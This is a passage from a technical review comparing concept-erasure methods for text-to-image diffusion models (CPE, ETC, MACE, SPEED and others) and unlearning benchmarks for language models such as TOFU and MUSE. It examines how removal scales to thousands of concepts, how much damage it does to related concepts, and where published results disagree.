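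OCE took 4.3 seconds and SPEED took 5.0. Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes preparing its preserved list. Their own time for OCE also excludes three seconds spent computing statistics on ordinary captions, a step a developer has to do only once.

The two papers report very different results for UCE after it removed the 100 celebrities. In the SPEED paper, the recognition rate was 0% for the targets and 20.9% for the preserved celebrities. In the OCE paper, it was 58.7% for the targets and 76.8% for the preserved celebrities. Both teams say they used the official code with its default settings, but the SPEED paper lists "person" as the substitute and the OCE paper lists "celebrity", which may explain part of the gap.

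It's also unclear how well these edits work on larger models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report that closed-form methods are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. They propose repeated closed-form updates that also set 80–90% of the cross-attention weights to zero, which concentrates the removal in fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues show only sample pictures for SPEED on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. OCE's scores on FLUX cover only explicit content, where it reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity from 44% to 23%. The tests with 50 or 100 targets all used Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5.

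## Can removal reach thousands of concepts?

One-step edits and merged adapters both ultimately replace one matrix with another, and their celebrity tests cover at most 100 names. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that such a linear change will disturb other concepts when it removes a target. (This Lee is not the lead author of the paper on continual unlearning.) Their method, CPE, instead adds small non-linear modules to the key and value matrices.

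### The limit of a linear change

An edit that adds $\Delta W$ to a key or value matrix shifts the matrix's output for an embedding $e$ by $\Delta W e$. SPEED can make this shift zero for every embedding on a list, but a concept's embedding varies with the rest of the prompt, so the edit may still affect a listed concept when it appears in a different prompt.

Lee and colleagues treat the embeddings of preserved concepts as random draws from several clusters. Cluster $r$ has a share $\pi_r$ of the embeddings, a centre $\mu_r$, and a spread $\sigma_r$ that is the same in every direction. For a single token, the average squared shift is then

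$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2=\Big(\sum_r\pi_r\sigma_r^2\Big)\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_r\pi_r\,\|\Delta W\mu_r\|^2 .$$

A null-space edit can make the second term zero. The first term depends only on the edit's size, so any edit large enough to remove a target causes some damage. In the earlier illustration of SPEED, the edit $\Delta=(-7/3,\,0)$ left the output for $p=(0,1)$ at exactly 1. If $p$ varies by 0.1 in each direction from sentence to sentence, its output typically shifts by $0.1\times 7/3\approx0.23$.

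This argument assumes that embeddings vary in every direction, but Seo and colleagues found that each concept's embeddings stay within a small number of directions. The argument therefore doesn't prove that linear edits must fail, because an edit could also avoid the preserved concepts' directions if enough others remain free. That gets harder as the list of preserved concepts grows, so the argument is stronger for long lists.

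### A gate that learns when to open

If a neighbouring concept has 30% of the component that triggers the edit for the target, a linear edit shifts it 30% as far as the target. A non-linear gate can break this proportion. For example, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(20(x-0.7))$ is 99.8% open for the target, at $x=1$, and 0.03% open for the neighbour, at $x=0.3$.

CPE trains one gated module for each target $c$. With the embeddings of a prompt's tokens in the columns of $E$, the module adds

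$$R_c(E)=\Delta W_c\,E\,A_c\,S_c$$

to the layer's keys or values. Here $\Delta W_c$ is a low-rank matrix like a LoRA adapter. The attention map $A_c$ mixes each token with the others in the prompt, and the diagonal matrix $S_c$ holds a gate value between 0 and 1 for each token.

The mixing helps with shared names. In CLIP's text encoder, a token's embedding depends only on the token itself and the words before it, so "Bill" has the same embedding in "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray". The attention map lets the gate for "Bill" also depend on the surname. SPM's gate follows a fixed formula that opens it at least halfway for either man.

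One training loss moves the target's keys and values towards those of its substitute. Another penalises any output from the module for related concepts, which a language model lists. The researchers add noise to these concepts' embeddings and blend pairs of them, so that the module doesn't just memorise the list. They also search repeatedly for small additions to the target's embedding that bring the concept back, and train the module to resist them.

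When several concepts are targeted, only the module with the most open gate changes each token. Small unwanted changes from 100 modules therefore can't add up the way they might with SPM. A gate can still open for the wrong token, though, and this becomes more likely as the number of modules grows.

Lee and colleagues tested CPE on 50 celebrities and, separately, on 100 artists' styles.

| Targets | Measure | Unedited model | MACE | CPE |
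|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 celebrities | Targets recognised | 91.4% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 50 celebrities | Preserved celebrities recognised | 90.9% | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| 100 styles | CLIP score, removed artists | 29.63 | 22.59 | 20.67 |
| 100 styles | CLIP score, preserved artists | 28.96 | 28.58 | 28.95 |
| 100 styles | Celebrities recognised | 90.9% | 10.8% | 89.8% |

The last row shows damage that MACE's own tests didn't detect. After MACE removed 100 styles, the model lost the ability to generate almost all its celebrities, who weren't on the list of concepts to preserve. With CPE, the model could still generate nearly all of them.

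The gate accounts for only part of the result. Without it, 9.8% of the 50 target celebrities remained, and the model kept 84.0% of the celebrities it was meant to preserve. Without the loss that protects related concepts, removal was almost complete, but retention fell further, to 72.5%. A gate must be trained to ignore concepts close to a target. For artists' styles, which are less closely related to the targets, the gate mattered more than the protective loss.

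### The earlier claim of 1,000 edits

Before CPE, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported successful edits of far more concepts, up to 1,000, in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, EMCID, changes the text encoder and leaves the image model unchanged. For each concept, EMCID first uses 200 training steps to find what an inner layer should output so that the prompt leads to the substitute. A closed-form calculation then fits all the new outputs into several layers at once.

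The 1,000 concepts were artists' styles, each replaced with "art". Xiong and colleagues use sample pictures to show that the styles are gone. Their scores for this test measure how well the edited model preserves 500 other artists' styles and handles ordinary captions, and EMCID scored well after as many edits as had ruined the model with UCE. This is good evidence that a model can still work after 1,000 edits, but weak evidence that the 1,000 styles were removed, especially since Stable Diffusion v1.4 can't reliably imitate most artists in the first place.

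Removing a famous style can also be incomplete. After Xiong and colleagues erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model could still reproduce *The Starry Night*, so they had to erase the painting's title too. For objects, they did score the edits directly, on lists of up to 300 ImageNet classes, but that test mostly measured how well the model replaced each class with a similar one.

### From separate gates to one shared module

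In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo and colleagues, including three of CPE's authors, introduced ETC, a method designed for longer lists of targets. ETC trains one shared module, rather than one per target, to rewrite the text embeddings before they guide image generation.

ETC starts by modelling each concept as a cloud of embeddings. The researchers put each name into 2,582 sentences and record the embedding of its last token, which can contain information from the rest of the name. They then describe the cloud with a mixture of four Student's t-distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal distribution but have heavier tails. With two degrees of freedom, as in ETC, about 5.7% of a one-dimensional t-distribution lies more than four units from its centre, compared with 0.006% of a standard normal distribution.

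Heavy tails matter because an unusual sentence can push a name's embedding far from its usual place. In a test with 50 target celebrities, 9.0% of pictures still showed the target when the researchers used normal distributions, compared with 0.24% when they used t-distributions.

The next step is to decide where each cloud should go. ETC picks a concept that resembles the target without being too close to it, adds that concept's nearest neighbours to make three, and merges their clouds. It then computes an affine optimal transport map, which moves one cloud onto another while moving the points as little as possible, using only a shift and a linear stretch. In one dimension, with means $m_1,m_2$ and spreads $s_1,s_2$, the map is

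$$T(x)=m_2+\frac{s_2}{s_1}(x-m_1).$$

An embedding from an unusual sentence is therefore mapped to an unusual part of the new cloud, which should help preserve the picture's composition. ETC also restores each embedding's original length, because blending shortens embeddings and weakens their effect.

Blending three people is supposed to produce a face that belongs to nobody, whereas with a single replacement, the model might draw another real person under the target's name. One replacement removed the targets just as well as three and kept slightly more of the other celebrities, so the scores alone wouldn't justify using three. With ten replacements, 3.9% of the targets remained.

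### Preserving the edge of the cloud

UCE, MACE and CPE all need a list of concepts to preserve. ETC instead takes its examples of what to preserve from the edge of each target's own cloud of points. In its largest test, it treats the inner 80% of the cloud as the target and trains the module to leave points outside that region unchanged.

The position of the boundary determines how much gets removed. In the 50-celebrity test, a boundary at 70% left 2.3% of targets recognisable and kept 89.7% of the other celebrities. A boundary at 99.9% left only 0.16% of targets recognisable but kept only 82.5% of the others. The researchers chose 90% for that test, which left 0.24% of targets recognisable and kept 89.4% of the others.

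ETC also trains the module to leave random noise vectors unchanged, and this training accounts for much of the retention. With noise alone, retention was 88.1%, so the edge points added little more than one percentage point. A list of similar concepts gave 89.5%. The main advantage of the edge points is that nobody has to write such a list for thousands of targets.

The module is a mixture of experts, which consists of several small networks and a router that chooses which of them process each embedding. For the longest list, it has 16 experts and uses 12 at a time. It is trained to move target embeddings to their new positions and return the preserved ones unchanged.

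Seo and colleagues compared this design with other modules of about the same size on the 50 celebrities.

| Module | Targets recognised | Preserved celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 7.9% | 88.1% |
| Ordinary non-linear network | 5.7% | 89.1% |
| Gated non-linear network | 0.5% | 88.8% |
| Mixture of experts | 0.2% | 89.4% |

The linear module kept most of the other celebrities but failed to remove some of the targets. This fits the trade-off Lee and colleagues describe, since training can reduce damage by weakening the edit. Dividing the network into experts made little difference in this comparison, which covers only 50 concepts, but it may help more with thousands.

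To stop people from deleting the module, ETC's final step damages the path from the text to the image and trains the module to compensate. Without the module, the model makes poor pictures of everything. This can protect a model whose owner releases only the edited version, but it doesn't help with Stable Diffusion v1.4, because the original weights are already public.

### The test on 2,072 concepts

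Seo and colleagues removed 949 celebrities, 693 artists' styles and 430 characters from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then collected 8,120 responses from 203 people, who compared a picture from the original model with one from an edited model. The judges didn't know which method had made the second picture or whether the concept was supposed to be gone.

The table gives harmonic scores for this test and, in the first column, for the smaller test on 50 celebrities, where an automatic detector judged the results.

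| Method | 50 celebrities | 949 celebrities | 693 styles | 430 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETC | 94.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| CPE | 93.6 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 57.9 |
| MACE | 90.3 | 52.7 | 43.4 | 27.2 |
| SPEED | 83.6 | 34.0 | 31.6 | 22.2 |

With 50 celebrities, ETC, CPE and MACE all score above 90 and are within four points of each other. On the long list, ETC scores 25 points higher than MACE for celebrities and more than 50 points higher for characters. A developer who chose a method from the short test would have had little warning of these larger gaps.

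The two tests differ in more than the number of targets. The long list mixes three kinds of concept, and people judged the results instead of the detector. But even much smaller increases in the number of targets can do damage. Tu and colleagues found that going from 10 to 20 removed objects lowered MACE's accuracy on preserved objects from 92.9% to 79.9%.

The separate figures for celebrities show how the methods failed. The results for SAFREE, which tries to filter out unwanted concepts during generation without changing the weights, give a rough idea of how people judge pictures from a nearly unchanged model.

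| Method | Removed celebrities judged present | Preserved celebrities judged present |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| ETC | 9.9% | 68.8% |
| CPE | 16.4% | 54.4% |
| MACE | 39.6% | 46.8% |
| SPEED | 21.6% | 21.7% |

After SPEED's edit, people recognised the removed and preserved celebrities equally often, so the edit was no longer selective. This is probably because such a varied list left too few free directions. MACE was only slightly more selective.

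ETC was selective, but about one picture in ten still showed a celebrity it was supposed to remove. If SAFREE's 90.1% is close to what the unedited model would get, ETC also lost more than a fifth of the celebrities it was supposed to preserve. For both styles and characters, the paper reports that 13.0% of removed concepts and 71.9% of preserved ones were still present. The identical figures may be a coincidence or a copying error.

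These averages are little help in judging whether any one person on the list was removed. There were about four responses for each removed concept, and those had to cover six methods as well as the preserved concepts. The failures could be spread evenly across the list, or the model could still generate a few dozen famous people almost as well as before. This difference matters more than the average to someone who has asked a provider to remove their face.

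It's also unclear whether the judges recognised the concepts themselves. Few people know 693 artists by their style, so many judges probably compared the edited picture with the original beside it. If the picture had changed, they may have marked as lost a preserved concept that someone familiar with the artist or celebrity would still have recognised.

Seo and colleagues also gave the same pictures to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and its results support this possibility. It recognised 96% of ETC's preserved celebrities, compared with 68.8% for people, but also 15% of the removed ones. ETC had the highest harmonic score in all three domains (90, 87 and 88). However, several of the other methods' scores don't match the percentages printed with them, so ETC's lead over CPE on styles could be 13 points or only one, depending on which numbers are wrong.

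After the 2,072 removals, ETC scored almost the same as the original model on ordinary captions, with an FID of 13.96 against 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.28 against 31.34. CPE's FID rose to 16.38. MACE did far worse, with an FID of 88.34 and a CLIP score of 18.24. ETC's remaining problems are therefore with specific people, styles and characters rather than general image quality.

The comparison has two other limitations. First, Seo and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods, none of which had been designed for a list this long, although they did tune UCE and MACE for the task. Second, all the targets were celebrities, artists or characters, so the test doesn't show whether ETC could remove hundreds of ordinary object classes.

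### A correction to UCE's score

Seo and colleagues report 1.43% for UCE's retention in the 50-celebrity test, far below the 31.9% that Li and colleagues measured. Lee and colleagues report 34.42% in a table whose results for other older methods match those in the ETC paper. The next column of that table lists 1.43 as UCE's score on a different measure.

The 1.43% is therefore almost certainly a copying error. Using 34.42% instead would raise UCE's harmonic score from below 3 to about 51. UCE still did serious damage with 50 targets, but it did not erase nearly every celebrity.

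### Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large

Seo and colleagues also tested ETC on a newer and larger model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 515 targets. This time, 153 people gave 6,120 responses.

| Targets | Removed concepts judged present | Preserved concepts judged present | Harmonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 celebrities | 23.1% | 72.9% | 74.8 |
| 151 styles | 28.1% | 74.0% | 72.9 (printed as 61.6) |
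| 114 characters | 11.7% | 69.3% | 77.7 |

The printed score for styles doesn't follow from the two percentages, which give 72.9. Either the score or one of the percentages must be wrong.

If the percentages are right, ETC removed celebrities and styles less reliably here than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, even though it had only a quarter as many concepts to remove. More than a quarter of the pictures for removed styles still showed the style. The method carries over to a newer architecture, but we can't infer from the result on 2,072 concepts how many it could remove from a different model.

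SPEED did worse, keeping 42.5% of the preserved celebrities and 19.5% of the preserved styles. The test didn't include MACE or CPE.

### What thousands of removals cost

CPE trains a module for every target, which takes about seven minutes each, so its total time grows in line with the list. ETC trains its shared module once. These are the times for 2,072 concepts on Nvidia A6000 chips:

| | MACE | CPE | ETC |
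|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 42.2 hours | none | 5.6 hours |
| Training | 38.5 hours | 241.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Total | 80.7 hours | 241.7 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Time per picture | 5.61 s | 7.03 s | 6.17 s |

The paper lists ETC's total as 7.37 hours, but the two parts add up to 8.34. With either total, ETC is roughly ten times faster than MACE and 30 times faster than CPE.

MACE's merged adapters add no delay, so its 5.61 seconds is effectively the original model's time. ETC takes 10% longer. Its module runs once per picture and adds very little arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from how the software runs it. The module has 75 million parameters, or 7.6% of the model's size. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it adds 1.6%.

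ETC's advantage is smaller when requests arrive one at a time. CPE needs one more module for each new target, while ETC would have to retrain its shared module. Retraining would still take only about three hours if the developer had kept the data for the earlier targets.

CPE is also harder to defeat with prompts designed to bring back removed content. In a test on explicit content, an attack called UnlearnDiff succeeded in 30.3% of cases against CPE and 52.8% against ETC. Adding CPE's adversarial training to ETC lowered the attack's success rate against ETC to 28.8%, but raised the combined time for training and generating the test pictures from 0.35 to 3.31 hours.

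No other team appears to have repeated the test on 2,072 concepts, and later methods use much shorter lists. Sun and colleagues removed up to 100 celebrities with OCE, and a separate team, also cited as Sun and colleagues, trained HyperErase on 14 concepts. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues removed 100 styles one after another with CEASE. The edited model still made coherent paintings when prompted with the removed artists' names, while models edited with RECE or gradient projection produced badly degraded pictures.

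## Why does one method succeed on 100 celebrities and fail on 10 objects?

MACE appears in most of the comparisons so far, and its results are hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues used it to remove 100 celebrities and left only 4.3% of them recognisable. When other researchers used it to remove ten ordinary objects, more than 70% of the pictures still showed the target.

The object results come from two papers that present competing methods. Li and colleagues tested their moving mask, Sculpting Memory, and Deng and colleagues tested ScaPre. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the targets after attempted removal with each older method.

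| Method | Ten Imagenette classes, test of the moving mask | Ten Imagenette classes, test of ScaPre | 50 ImageNet classes, test of ScaPre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 89.9% | 87.7% |
| MACE | 73.2% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| SPM | 52.9% | 47.4% | 76.5% |
| ESD | 29.7% (ESD-x), 0% (ESD-u) | 38.7% | 19.6% |

The two tests on ten classes gave fairly similar results overall, but they aren't independent, because all five members of the ScaPre team also worked on the moving mask. Results for individual classes also differ. After MACE's edit, the classifier recognised parachutes in 16% of pictures in one test and 89% in the other. The tests used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

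The number of classes doesn't explain MACE's failure. Li and colleagues also tested shorter lists, and MACE left 80% of the targets recognisable with three classes and 81% with six. If the removals were interfering with one another, MACE should have done much better with three classes than with ten.

### Are faces easier to remove than objects?

To make a celebrity unrecognisable, a model only has to draw a different face, whereas to remove a church it has to draw something that isn't a church. Removing celebrities may therefore need a smaller change than removing objects.

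*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee et al., 2024) found that celebrities are easy to remove. It tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5, removing 33 concepts one at a time. All seven left the celebrity in fewer than 10% of pictures, compared with 63% for the unedited model. Artistic styles remained in 4% to 41% of pictures, depending on the method, and characters and other intellectual property in 3% to 35%. The benchmark excludes objects because Moon and colleagues think few people would want to remove something as general as a car, so it can't directly show that objects are harder.

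MACE's results on individual objects fit this explanation badly. To remove the English springer, a breed of dog, a model only has to draw another breed instead, which is about as small a change as swapping one face for another. Yet springers were among the classes MACE handled worst, with 94% still recognisable in one test and 93% in the other.

Objects also have more names than people do. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used MACE to remove ten objects one at a time. CLIP still recognised the target in 15.6% of pictures, and in 37.7% when the prompts used synonyms or closely related words, such as "kitten" for a cat. Synonyms are therefore a weakness, but they don't explain the Imagenette results, because the prompts that Li and colleagues list name the class directly, as in "a photo of tench".

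### The case for unsuitable settings

MACE removed too little in some teams' tests, but other teams have removed objects with it successfully. Lu and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class from a separate copy of the model and left 8.5% of targets recognisable. Tu and colleagues removed 30 objects along with 30 celebrities, and MACE left 9% of the objects. Liu and colleagues used it to remove 20 everyday classes, and it left 3%. In the last two tests, MACE also heavily damaged the objects it was supposed to keep.

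A likely reason is that MACE needs different settings for objects. Lu and colleagues trained the object adapters at a tenth of the learning rate they used for celebrities. They also set the preservation weight separately for each class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for cats, airplanes and ships. They list no values for Imagenette, so anyone removing churches or chain saws has to find their own. Deng and colleagues write that they ran the official code with "recommended settings".

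A test of MACE on objects could also protect the targets by accident, because MACE normally preserves a set of MS-COCO captions that has to be left out when the targets are objects. The 50 classes in the ScaPre test include pizza, laptops and umbrellas, which often appear in such captions. If the captions stayed in, the edit would have preserved some of the objects it was meant to remove. This is a guess, but it would explain why the edit seems to have changed very little. After 50 removals, MACE's CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.2, compared with 31.4 for the unedited model.

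Researchers have little reason to spend days tuning a competitor's method. Lu and colleagues, for example, got mediocre results when they used two older methods, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation, to remove several concepts with the suggested settings, and they didn't tune either method further.

The 50-class results are also strangely regular. Forget-Me-Not and MACE work differently, yet MACE's residual accuracy is exactly 1.0 percentage point lower than Forget-Me-Not's in 41 of the 50 classes and within a point of it in the other nine. In the ScaPre paper's separate test of 25 similar classes, Forget-Me-Not scores exactly 6, 7 or 8 points below the unedited model in every class, and ESD's scores are also always a whole number of points below the unedited model's. Separate measurements of different models would normally vary much more. There may be a harmless explanation, but until another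 team repeats these tests, the 78.9% is weak evidence about MACE.

SPM's weakness on objects seems more likely to be real. Liu and colleagues, who were also testing a competing method, found that nearly half the targets remained with 20 SPM adapters installed. That is close to the 47–53% in the two Imagenette tests.

Unsuitable settings are therefore the best explanation for MACE's results, although celebrities are probably also easier to remove. A researcher with no competing method could test this by tuning MACE on the ten Imagenette classes and reporting both how well it removes the targeted classes and how well it retains everything else.

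### When a perfect score means a broken model

ESD-u scored a perfect 0% on Imagenette, but the model drew mostly noise. UCE and RECE also reached 0% on the 50 ImageNet classes. Their CLIP scores on ordinary captions were about 22, and their FIDs were 57 and 63, compared with an FID of 14 for the unedited model.

Damage to the model may also explain why ESD appears to do better with 50 classes than with ten in the first table. It left 38.7% of the targets recognisable with ten classes but only 19.6% with 50. Its CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 28.2 over the same range, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from worse pictures.

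A high retention accuracy can be just as misleading. When Li and colleagues tried to remove six Imagenette classes, MACE kept 97% of the remaining classes recognisable, more than any other method in the comparison, but it also left 81% of the targets in place.

FID can improve after a removal, as it did when Lu and colleagues used MACE to remove 100 artistic styles. But in the test of CPE, a model edited this way had also lost the ability to depict nearly all celebrities. FID doesn't detect this kind of damage because it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt.

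### A score that depends on the competition

Papers often combine removal and quality into one number, but this can introduce new problems. Deng and colleagues use a score called UQ, for "Unlearn & Quality". With $A$ for residual accuracy and $C$ for the CLIP score on ordinary captions, it is

$$\mathrm{UQ}=100\cdot\frac{2\tilde A\tilde C}{\tilde A+\tilde C},\qquad \tilde A=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-A}{s_A}\right),\qquad \tilde C=\sigma\!\left(\frac{C-\mu_C}{s_C}\right).$$

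Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation across all the methods compared. Adding or removing one method therefore changes the scores of the others.

The effect can be large. The next table compares the printed scores for the 50-class test with scores recalculated from the same data without UCE and RECE, the two methods that had ruined the model. The averages include the unedited model, because doing so reproduces the printed scores for ScaPre, ESD and MACE when UCE and RECE are kept in.

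| Method | UQ as printed | UQ without UCE and RECE |
|---|---|---|
| ScaPre | 65.3 | 51.9 |
| ESD | 56.4 | 28.0 |
| SPM | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| MACE | 38.1 | 44.1 |

With UCE and RECE included, the average CLIP score is 28.2, the same as ESD's. Without them, the average rises to 30.0 and ESD drops from second place to last. ScaPre stays first, but its lead over MACE shrinks from 27 points to eight.

Deng and colleagues tried two other ways of normalising the scores for ten classes, and ScaPre came first with both. But these also depend on which methods are compared. One gives zero to whichever method is worst on either measure, so their own earlier method, Sculpting Memory, scored zero because its CLIP score was 0.02 below the next lowest. The harmonic score avoids this problem because it uses only a method's own removal and retention rates.

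### Can a classifier recognise a style?

These scores depend on the accuracy of the classifiers used to produce them. According to Moon and colleagues, the GIPHY detector identifies celebrities with 98% accuracy, but styles and characters are harder to judge. For those, they used InternVL, a vision-language model that was right for 82.5% of test images of styles and 83.2% of test images of characters. A second model, Qwen, was right for 76.1% and 85.1%. Because InternVL gets about one judgement in six wrong, a difference of a few points between two methods may mean nothing. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores may be imperfect, but they expect the scores to show meaningful differences between methods.

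Li and colleagues avoided styles for this reason. They point out that some researchers train their own style classifiers, which pick up biases from the training data. Others rely on FID or CLIP score, which don't reliably show whether a picture has a particular style. The test on 2,072 concepts used human judges, which avoids the classifiers' errors, but people disagree about styles too.

The choice of prompts matters too. Moon and colleagues used a language model to write roughly 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. With these prompts, even the unedited model produced a recognisable celebrity in only 63% of pictures, compared with 96% for the short prompts in MACE's test. The same accuracy after unlearning can therefore represent a much bigger drop in MACE's test than in Moon's.

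### Damage to related concepts

Moon and colleagues also measured damage to related concepts. For each target, they picked the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and generated ten pictures of each. The table shows averages over celebrities, styles, characters, and explicit or violent content. Receler is a fine-tuning method that trains a small adapter against prompts designed to bring the target back.

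| Method | Pictures that still show the target | Pictures that correctly show a related concept |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.9% | 59.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% |

The three methods that removed the most also roughly halved the model's ability to draw related concepts. For example, the model drew a recognisable banana in eight out of ten pictures before Pikachu was removed, but in only four after removal with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. Some of MACE's bananas were also the wrong colour. Ten pictures are too few for a precise comparison, but the removals seem to have affected yellow things in general.

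Amara and colleagues tested several kinds of relationship between concepts. Their benchmark has over 100 concepts, with more than ten prompts for each and ten images per prompt. They removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used CLIP to check whether the model could still generate related concepts.

| Removed concept and relative | Unedited model | After MACE | After Receler |
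|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers | 85.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Similar artists, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne | 69.0% | 49.2% | 22.8% |
| Members of one group, such as goldfish and koi | 92.1% | 66.9% | 36.7% |
| Common pairs, such as sun and moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 57.5% |

UCE preserved similar-looking objects much better, at 82.7%, but it left 41.8% of the target objects recognisable. Amara and colleagues conclude that these methods aren't ready for deployment. However, wherever a method needed a substitute, they used the empty prompt, which Bui and colleagues had found to be a poor default. A better substitute might have reduced the damage. Still, each of these losses followed the removal of a single concept, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by removing fewer concepts.

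Benchmarks may also miss the most fragile concepts. Bui and colleagues found that the unedited model drew bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes recognisably only about 60% of the time, and that removing any other concept damaged both. They saw the same pattern on Stable Diffusion v2.1, with bell cotes and projectors. Amara and colleagues, however, discarded concepts that models drew poorly, and Lu and colleagues chose celebrities that the model drew almost perfectly. Such tests probably underestimate the damage to concepts that a model draws less reliably.

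A more complete approach would check every pair of concepts. *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) proposes removing each concept on a list separately, then using every edited model to draw all the others. In one example, replacing George W. Bush with "kid" damaged pictures of Tony Blair but not of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Testing 100 concepts this way would take 100 edited models and cover 9,900 ordered pairs. It would show which single removals damage which concepts, but not the combined effect of removing all 100.

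### Old models and missing tests

People can sometimes recover a removed concept with specially designed prompts or further training. Moon and colleagues tested this after removing one concept at a time, but neither they nor Amara and colleagues report how the risk of recovery changes as more concepts are removed.

Most of the evidence also comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, both from 2022. Findings on these models may not hold even for v2.1, where CEASE left far more of its targets recognisable. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in datasets, measures and settings make comparisons between papers unreliable. Their software runs 12 methods under the same conditions, which could help settle disputes like the one over MACE. But 11 of the 12 use v1.4, the public leaderboard covers only nudity, and the researchers leave newer versions of Stable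 Diffusion for future work.

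## Do language models show the same difficulty?

Language models broadly show the same difficulty. They also lose related knowledge as removals add up, and removed material can return after further training. But most tests on language models are much smaller than the largest ones on image models, and some early failures were probably due more to a crude training method than to the number of targets.

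### Why facts are hard to isolate

In a language model, the question and the answer are both text and every layer processes both, so there is no single entry point like the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIT to Forget* that knowledge about a target is spread over many layers, and that the most relevant layers vary from request to request. Editing only a few fixed layers may therefore leave enough of that knowledge behind for it to return.

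In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four consecutive layers of Llama 3 8B at a time. Fine-tuning the early layers removed the target knowledge best without affecting related knowledge. One possible reason is that early layers store more facts. Another is that the training distorts the meaning of the target's name, in which case the facts may still be in the later layers.

Facts can also be recovered from other facts. If a model forgets that Anna is Ben's mother but knows that Anna is Carla's mother and that Ben is Carla's full brother, it can infer the forgotten fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it doesn't follow from what the model retains. *Breaking Chains* (2024) reports that existing methods often remove the answer to a direct question, such as who runs Tesla, but fail on indirect questions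 that depend on the same fact. Image models have a milder version of this problem, as when a model could still paint *The Starry Night* after losing "Vincent van Gogh". Thorough removal from a language model has to cover more facts than the request names.

The training goal often differs too. Image methods usually train the model to draw a substitute, while many language methods use gradient ascent to make the unwanted text less likely. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising $\log p$ rather than $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the next token in that text. Because $\log p$ has no minimum, training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text.

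### TOFU: 2, 10 or 20 invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned two small language models on them. The task is to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers could also train a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors. TOFU therefore tests data unlearning, and the reference model provides the correct result for comparison.

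To compare the two models, they computed a truth ratio for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R=\frac{\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}P(\hat a_k\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the $\hat a_k$ are five wrong answers, and the exponents adjust for answer length. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios have the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 means the distributions differ significantly, so the removal has failed.

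With two authors to forget, all four methods left the models' general usefulness nearly intact, but none passed the test. Some runs passed with 10 or 20 authors, but usefulness dropped sharply and the models sometimes produced gibberish. In one run with 10 authors, the damage was worst for the other invented authors, milder for real authors and hardly noticeable for general facts. In image models, too, the damage is worst for the concepts most similar to the target.

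These results don't isolate the effect of removing more authors, because the number of weight updates also grew. Five passes in batches of 32 come to about six updates for two authors and about 62 for 20. Some of the extra damage may come from the additional updates.

Newer methods work much better. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compares its method with NPO (a gentler alternative to gradient ascent) combined with training on the retained authors. Higher is better for both scores.

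| Authors removed | Usefulness, NPO | Forgetting, NPO | Usefulness, attention smoothing | Forgetting, attention smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.1 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 83.1 |
| 10 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| 20 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 78.2 |

Most of the decline occurs between two and 10 authors, and doubling the list to 20 adds less than one point to it. The early collapse on TOFU was therefore not due to a limit on how many authors a language model can forget.

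### MUSE: larger removals and repeated requests

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. The news test first removed articles totalling 0.8 million tokens. Without any protection for other knowledge, gradient ascent and NPO reduced the score on questions about the retained articles from 55.2 to zero. Adding a term that keeps predictions on retained text close to the original ones raised NPO's score on these questions to 45.4, but the model forgot much less. It scored 49.0 on questions about the removed articles, compared with 63.9 before the removal and 33.1 for a model retrained without them.

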